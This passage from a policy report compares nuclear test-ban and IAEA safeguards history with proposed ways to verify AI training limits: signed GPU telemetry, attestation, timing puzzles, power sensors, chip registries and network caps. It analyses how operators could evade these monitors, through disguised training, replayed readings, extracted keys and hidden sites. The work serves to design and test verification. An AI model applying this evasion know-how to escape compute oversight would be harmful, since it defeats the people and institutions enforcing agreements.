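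The monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO says it can identify events consistent with a nuclear test of about 500 tons or more, and that these were far too small for it to determine their cause. This limit is higher than the committee's 90 tons, probably because identifying an explosion takes a clearer signal than detecting a tremor. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a pattern that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and would neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test but calls the public evidence inconclusive.

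An inspection might have settled the matter. The National Research Council judged that inspectors would very probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons if they knew where to look and nobody obstructed them. But the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which requires nine more ratifications. An AI verifier with excellent sensors but no right of entry could be similarly unable to resolve a suspicious power reading.

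The United States is still studying the signals that muffled explosions produce on its instruments. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a series of seven experiments in Nevada, including one in 2023 that detonated 16.3 metric tons of chemical explosive in an underground chamber. Singh (2026) reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* that the government carried out another chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to improve detection of muffled tests. AI verifiers would also have to test ways of disguising workloads, but they could do so with a few GPUs.

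### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs nuclear safeguards to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It measures success partly by "significant quantities", the approximate amounts at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. The IAEA sets these at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

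Iraq had accepted safeguards, and inspectors visited its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), those facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work elsewhere, but the IAEA had no hard information.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors gained far more access and found nuclear activities at 30 sites, of which Iraq had declared only Tuwaitha, according to the Washington Institute, a US think tank. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* traces the secrecy to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Scientists from the programme said the attack made Iraq abandon an open route to plutonium and enrich uranium at undeclared facilities instead. Iraq therefore had to build and supply a second set of facilities without attracting attention. This was expensive, but it let Iraq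 defeat the routine inspections without tampering with any instruments.

Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq later admitted it had also intended to divert its declared, safeguarded highly enriched uranium. Iraq planned to do this after an inspection in November 1990 and have the uranium in a form suitable for weapons by April 1991. Inspections were six months apart, so Iraq could have completed most or all of the work before inspectors returned. An AI verifier who visits on a predictable schedule would give an operator a similar opportunity.

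Even with inspectors in the country, it took years to learn the full extent of Iraq's weapons work. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq denied any work on nuclear weapons until October 1991, during the seventh inspection, and had gone to great lengths to conceal or destroy evidence. It released much more information after Hussein Kamel, a senior general, left the country in August 1995. Physical evidence mattered, but so did Iraq's defeat in war and Kamel's departure, and no verification system can count on events like these.

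The agency responded by looking for activities that states had not declared. In an interview published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, a former safeguards official recalls that the experience in Iraq had made it clear that stronger safeguards would make no sense unless they could also show that nothing undeclared was happening at places the agency already knew about. In 1997, the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and wider access to facilities. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *IAEA Additional Protocol* notes that the protocol is voluntary, so a state that wants to hide something can decline to join.

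Verification is much easier when a state wants to cooperate, as South Africa did. SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, recounts that the country built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993. The government then invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to visit every site involved. Inspectors could compare the government's account with what they found, instead of having to discover the programme themselves.

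### Particles that survived at Kalaye Electric

In 2003, the IAEA wanted to take samples from a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran, where it suspected undeclared uranium enrichment work. Such work sheds microscopic uranium particles that settle on floors, walls and equipment. The agency's director general called on Iran to allow the sampling (IAEA, 2003), and the blog MideastWeb quotes the agency as repeating the request in July. Inspectors did not take samples until August, after Iran had altered the premises.

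That September, the IAEA told Iran that the samples still contained particles of both highly enriched and low-enriched uranium. Iran had declared no material that matched them. The attempted disguise failed because removing equipment and renovating rooms doesn't remove every particle. It required some building work and months of diplomatic delay, which is very little compared with what an enrichment programme requires.

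However, the particles did not show where the uranium was enriched. A diplomat told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that inspectors had found them on imported centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The particles could therefore have arrived with the machines. The amount was also far smaller than the 25 kilograms that the agency treats as significant. The samples proved that Iran's account was incomplete, but investigators still had to work out what had happened.

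Material evidence is useful to a verifier mainly because it persists. Iran could delay the inspectors for months without making the evidence disappear. Sampling also didn't depend on Iran's instruments or records, although the inspectors still needed permission to enter.

### Instruments that both sides can trust

Inspectors can't be present all the time, so they leave equipment behind. A seal on a container shows at the next visit whether somebody has opened it, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Cameras record activity between visits. Some instruments digitally sign their data so that inspectors can detect any later change. But a signature can't show that the sensor was measuring the right thing, so inspectors also need seals and cameras to protect the sensor.

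If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors lose track of the material, but they can usually count or measure it again. If a power sensor on AI chips stops for a week, no later measurement of the chips will show a verifier what they computed in that time, so a gap in the record could be as serious as a suspicious reading.

The inspector worries that the host has rigged the measuring instrument to give innocent readings, and the host worries that it collects secrets or contains a hidden transmitter. Both would like to be the last to examine it before use, but only one can be. They can instead build the instrument together, or make several identical copies and randomly choose which to install and which to take apart. To protect secrets, the instrument can also process its measurements internally and display only whether the item passed, but both sides then have to trust the processing as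 well as the sensor.

The test-ban network shows why shared instruments can be worth having even when they are less sensitive than national ones. The National Research Council found that US monitoring systems outperformed the international network, but that secrecy could prevent the United States from using data from its own systems in diplomacy. The international stations provide evidence that every country can discuss. By 2012, most of the seismic stations had certificates for data quality, data authenticity and protection against tampering. The equipment still needs upkeep, and two of the six underwater listening stations were damaged and out of operation in 2010.

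AI chips complicate this arrangement because the monitoring instrument may be part of the chip itself. A state might distrust on-chip telemetry if a rival's company designed the chip. States could jointly build a sensor for the power cable, but the host might still worry that the readings would reveal trade secrets.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Computation leaves no physical residue like the particles at Kalaye. A nuclear explosion produces large amounts of energy and radioactive debris in a fraction of a second, according to the National Research Council, whereas a GPU turns electricity into heat that soon disperses. The trained model remains, but the operator can copy the file elsewhere and delete it from the original machine. Electricity bills, purchase records and employees' memories may last longer, but none reveals exactly what the chips computed. Verifiers therefore need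 to record signals while the work is running.

Software also gives the evader much more room to experiment. An AI operator can test a disguise privately on a single GPU, against a home-made copy of the monitor, and try another version the next day. The National Research Council found that little new had been learned about muffling nuclear tests in the decade before 2012, while detection had improved considerably. Its 2002 assessment had noted that experiments with other ways of hiding a test would probably be detected. Estimates that a nuclear disguise is hard to perfect may therefore be a poor guide to software disguises. Verifiers can experiment just as easily as the operator, but they don't know which disguise the operator has chosen.

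Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a single unexplained particle can justify an investigation. AI chips, by contrast, are numerous and have many legitimate uses, and the same chip can run a chatbot and later train a forbidden model. Finding a chip somewhere unexpected might point to smuggling, but it would not show what the chip had been used for.

Large-scale training, like a nuclear programme, needs a substantial physical site. Reaching the former US threshold of 10^26 operations in four months takes about 10,000 chips. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site would draw about 14 megawatts. Hiding the site would mean concealing its power supply, its cooling system and deliveries of thousands of chips. These signs could help to locate an undeclared data centre, but not to identify covert work inside a declared one. Iraq hid nuclear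 work both at undeclared sites and at Tuwaitha, a declared site.

An AI agreement would also need its own definition of a significant violation. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the significant quantity would be about 3,200 chip-years, the equivalent of 3,200 chips running for a year. Disguised LoRA fine-tuning, which was among the hardest workloads to detect in the laboratory tests, would usually use far less. A verifier concerned only with new frontier models could tolerate missing some of it, much as the test-ban committee tolerated missing explosions of less than a ton.

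Small violations add up in AI, unlike small nuclear tests. Ten explosions of 100 tons can't replace one of 1,000 tons, but an operator can save a partly trained model and resume training later. In this respect, computation is more like uranium, which a state could divert a little at a time. At a site with 100,000 chips, 3,200 chip-years is 3.2 per cent of a year's capacity, less than the 5.9 per cent that the tightest power-based bound measured on the A100 would leave unexplained. A verifier therefore has to limit the total over months as well as the amount at any one time. The limit would also need regular revision, because better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes much less.

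## Securing the readings and adding other layers of verification

No classifier can correct for falsified telemetry, and an owner who controls a data centre's software is well placed to falsify it. Researchers have proposed ways to make the readings trustworthy and other checks to catch what the readings miss. Most of these proposals are designs supported by expert judgement and very few experiments.

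### Making telemetry hard to forge

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their classifier would need against an owner. They did not build or test any of them.

The monitoring program would have to read the chip's counters through a route the owner can't alter, such as a protected part of the GPU's firmware (its built-in low-level software).

The hardware would also have to sign each reading with a secret key. A signature alone doesn't prevent replay, because a recording of last week's inference readings would still have a valid signature. The verifier can detect replayed readings by sending a nonce, a random number used only once, and checking that the chip's signed reply includes it.

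Finally, the verifier would need proof that the monitoring software was genuine. Otherwise, an owner could leave the readings alone and install a classifier that labels every workload as inference. Secure boot, which lets a machine start only with approved software, would help prevent this.

These protections stop an operator from falsifying readings but not from disguising the work, so even if they worked perfectly, the detection rates from the telemetry tests would not change. They also depend on the chip's key staying secret, because an operator who extracted it could sign false readings. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer for technical* proposes starting with forgeable telemetry anyway, on publicly funded computing clusters, to develop shared methods. That seems sensible, as the operators of those clusters have little reason to cheat.

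### What GPU attestation already covers

Some of the necessary technology already exists. NVIDIA's H100 offers Confidential Computing, which keeps a customer's code and data secret from the machine's owner and can attest to the software that processes them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

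Attestation is not the same as signed telemetry. In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues wrote that attestation could verify where a program came from and that it was isolated from others, but not how it used the chip. The H100 had no sealed activity log, and a host with full control could reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Newer chips may do better, but in mid-2026 Rahman and Tajdari were still calling for someone to build the necessary hardware.

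Confidential Computing also assumes a weaker opponent than an owner under investigation by a foreign inspectorate, who has the chips in its possession and plenty of time. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from what it promises to resist, and that researchers have broken such protections cheaply.

The RAND paper questions whether current chips are secure enough, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's comparable security technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but hardware flaws usually require a new chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

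### Testing a GPU that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted readings. In their scheme, the verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late. They tested four kinds of puzzle:

- proof of work, the guessing puzzle used in cryptocurrency mining
- a verifiable delay function, a chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed it up
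- multiplying large matrices, which occupies the units that do most AI arithmetic
- a memory test, in which the verifier stores random data in the GPU's memory and, at unpredictable times, requests a calculation that has to read it

Proof of work gives a noisy signal because solving times depend on luck. The standard deviation of the solving times equals their average, so the standard error after averaging n of them is 1/√n of that average. For a 10 per cent slowdown to be three times as large as this error, n must be 900. The delay function gave much more consistent times.

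The verifier can check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. If the GPU claims that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, r, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one such test, and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five. For the experiment's 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, five tests take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

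Larger language models running alongside the puzzles delayed the answers more. The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of test data on an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had to come from the server's main memory instead of the GPU's own. A model with 72 billion weights pushed some of the test data out of the GPU, which visibly delayed the answers.

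Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as detecting training, but Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles alongside inference. A late answer shows that the GPU is busy but doesn't identify the workload. Monfared and colleagues also set no alarm thresholds and report no detection or false-alarm rates. The memory test would interfere with legitimate work too, since it takes up 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of the memory on a standard H100. It therefore seems best suited to chips that the operator has declared idle or reserved for small models.

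The method also assumes that the operator can't get the answers from another machine. Monfared and colleagues propose using small rounding differences to identify which GPU model did the calculation, but these differences can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model. A verifier would therefore need separate evidence that the operator has no undeclared chips.

### Sensors that belong to the verifier

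An external sensor doesn't depend on the GPU's software or secret key. Gargiulo and Kulp say that an observer can read the power signal without the operator's cooperation. This is true only once the probe is in place, because installing it and keeping it there require the operator's consent or a government that can compel it.

The verifier has to protect the sensor from the operator. The RAND paper suggests enclosures that reveal tampering, cameras, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. To reassure the operator, both sides could vet the sensors, as happens with nuclear safeguards instruments, and keep them off the internet so that inspectors would have to read them on site.

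### Accounting for the declared work

Even a trustworthy sensor can't show whether the operator's account of the work is true. Three design studies therefore combine sensors with other checks. The RAND paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is a November 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman also works. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) summarises an August 2024 workshop. The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because Kulp co-wrote the workshop paper, the RAND paper and the study of the current probe.

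The RAND paper proposes re-running samples of the declared work to check that it happened, and using power sensors to check whether it accounts for everything the chips did. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and the verifier can account for 90 per cent of those hours. The remaining 720,000 chip-hours would allow about 2.6 × 10^24 operations if each chip performs 10^15 per second. At that rate, covert training would take more than three years to reach 10^26 operations.

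The verifier can re-run a fairly small sample. If 1 per cent of the declared segments were false, the chance that 300 randomly chosen segments included at least one would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. The RAND paper warns that an operator might construct records that pass the check, and lists detecting such records as an unsolved problem.

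Even honest work can be hard to count, because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from the MIRI report, a run that needs 10^25 operations on paper might use 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. If the verifier allowed for repetition that never took place, 5 × 10^24 operations could go unexplained. Re-running the work did make the power bound β much tighter on the A100, but only when the verifier knew the clock speed.

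A network tap provides separate evidence by copying some of the data passing between servers so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the operator keeps the data but commits to its contents in advance. The verifier can later demand that a random part of it be checked in a secure environment that releases only an agreed result.

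The MIRI report favors limiting network speed between groups of chips. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. Text takes only a few bytes per token, so a chatbot could still send its answers. But groups training one model together normally must exchange updates for all of its weights. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is 140 gigabytes, which would take almost four hours at an illustrative ten megabytes per second. A group working alone would need about 25 years to reach 10^26 operations.

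This approach is attractive because it restricts what the chips can do together, whatever their power signals look like. It wouldn't stop fine-tuning within one group, and it might prevent permitted work with images or video. The MIRI report also warns that training methods needing less communication could make it ineffective.

### Keeping track of the chips

None of these checks covers a machine that the verifier doesn't know about. The MIRI report recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because such centres are hard to find and several small sites may be able to train one model together. The supply chain is also unusually narrow. O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023.

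A registry would record each chip's owner and location, and inspectors would count the chips and check their serial numbers. They could check a random sample; if 1 per cent of the registered chips were missing, 300 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them missing. But a registry can't reveal chips that were never entered in it, so the verifier also has to monitor the factories and trace chips sold before the registry began.

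A chip could instead help prove its own location by replying to a nearby server with a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If an operator delays the reply, the chip only seems farther away. As with signed telemetry, the check fails if the operator can extract the chip's key and use it elsewhere.

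O'Gara and colleagues also discuss offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it receives a new licence from time to time. In principle, this would make a smuggled chip useless even if nobody found it. It would also let whoever issues the licences shut down another country's computers. The RAND paper suggests that several parties should have to approve any shutdown, but many governments would probably still object.

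### What people might reveal

Employees can report falsified readings, disguised training or a secret site. The RAND paper counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. It proposes regularly sending relevant employees to an office the verifier controls, so that the employer can't tell who has made a report. Interviews and national intelligence services could also uncover violations.

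These methods need little new technology, but the RAND paper calls their effectiveness unclear. A state could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and automation might reduce the number of people the project needs.

### How close the layers are to use

The MIRI report gives rough judgements, made in November 2024, of how feasible each technical measure is and how long it would take to develop.

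| Measure | Route to evasion it addresses | Feasibility and development time |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processor sealed in with the AI chip | All three, if it works as designed | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Power patterns recorded while inspectors view the code | Disguised work | High, under 2 years |
| Re-running declared work | Disguised work | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Disguised work | High, under 1 year |
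| Counting chips during inspections | Unmonitored machines | High, under 1 year |
| Location from response times | Unmonitored machines | High, 2–4 years |

A measure with "high" feasibility isn't necessarily hard to defeat. The MIRI report suggests that if verifiers can't see the code, an operator might make training look like inference by slowing it by 20 per cent. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp later tested caused a greater slowdown, and their probe still caught most of them. Kimpson's signature check resembles the power-pattern measure in the table, but has been tried on only one GPU.

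*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more sceptical. Its author would want at least one of three things before trusting a system that permits only inference: proof that accounts for more than 95 per cent of computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or re-running outputs so strictly that almost no hidden data could pass through them. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss verification methods, including analogue sensors and re-running work.

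### Whether layers multiply the difficulty

Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator facing monitors on the chip, the cluster and the building must evade all of them at once, so the costs accumulate. This is true only if the monitors fail for different reasons. For two monitors, A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

Two layers of verification that each miss 10 per cent of violations will together miss 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 10 per cent if the same violations evade both.

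Now suppose that both monitors rely on the same secret key and that there is a 5 per cent chance that the operator has extracted it. The combined miss rate becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

This is six times the rate for independent monitors. Adding more monitors that use the same key could never bring it below 5 per cent.

The experiments suggest that monitors of AI workloads share weaknesses. Diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise to detect with both GPU telemetry and the current probe. No one has published a test of both detectors on the same disguised runs, so the benefit of combining them is unknown. Re-running work and monitoring the network are more likely to fail independently of power sensors, because they check data instead of electrical measurements. But all these layers depend on access to the site, which a government could withdraw. The RAND paper suggests treating a refusal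 of access as a sign of a violation, which would at least discourage governments from refusing.

The layers also have to cover every way of evading detection. If a verifier would catch 99 per cent of falsified readings, 95 per cent of disguised training and 40 per cent of secret sites, a well-informed operator would choose a secret site. Raising the detection rate for disguised training to 99.9 per cent would therefore achieve nothing. For this reason, the RAND paper judges a system by its weakest part.

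More layers can also produce more false alarms. If two independent monitors each flag 3 per cent of permitted work and either can trigger an investigation, the combined rate is almost 6 per cent. Requiring both flags would reduce it to 0.09 per cent, but an operator would then have to evade only one monitor.

### Confidentiality, cost and unregistered sites

Companies and governments may refuse checks that could expose their models, and even power readings can reveal a model's design. The usual proposal is to analyse the data in a small computing centre that both sides guard. The verifier would check that the equipment works correctly, while the operator would ensure that only a result such as "pass" or "fail" leaves the building. Nobody has shown that rival states would trust such a centre, and the MIRI report likens the sensitivity of this information to that of nuclear weapon locations.

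The cost depends heavily on how much uncertainty the verifier can accept. One sensor per chip would require millions of devices and staff to install and protect them, so a verifier might settle for one per rack. External sensors and some network equipment can be added to existing chips, which avoids the $120 billion cost of replacing them. The RAND paper limits its proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months, which would spare most universities and small companies.

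That limit makes unregistered sites harder to deal with, because an operator might divide a large run among facilities that are each too small to monitor. The MIRI report suggests that inspectors may have to cover sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips, which would make inspections more expensive and intrusive. Satellite images, suppliers' records and informants could help find such sites, but according to the RAND paper, satellite images and inspections probably wouldn't reliably reveal a well-hidden one. The paper also predicts that the problem will grow as chips improve and training needs less computation, and concludes that verification can delay the spread of a given capability but probably can't prevent it indefinitely.
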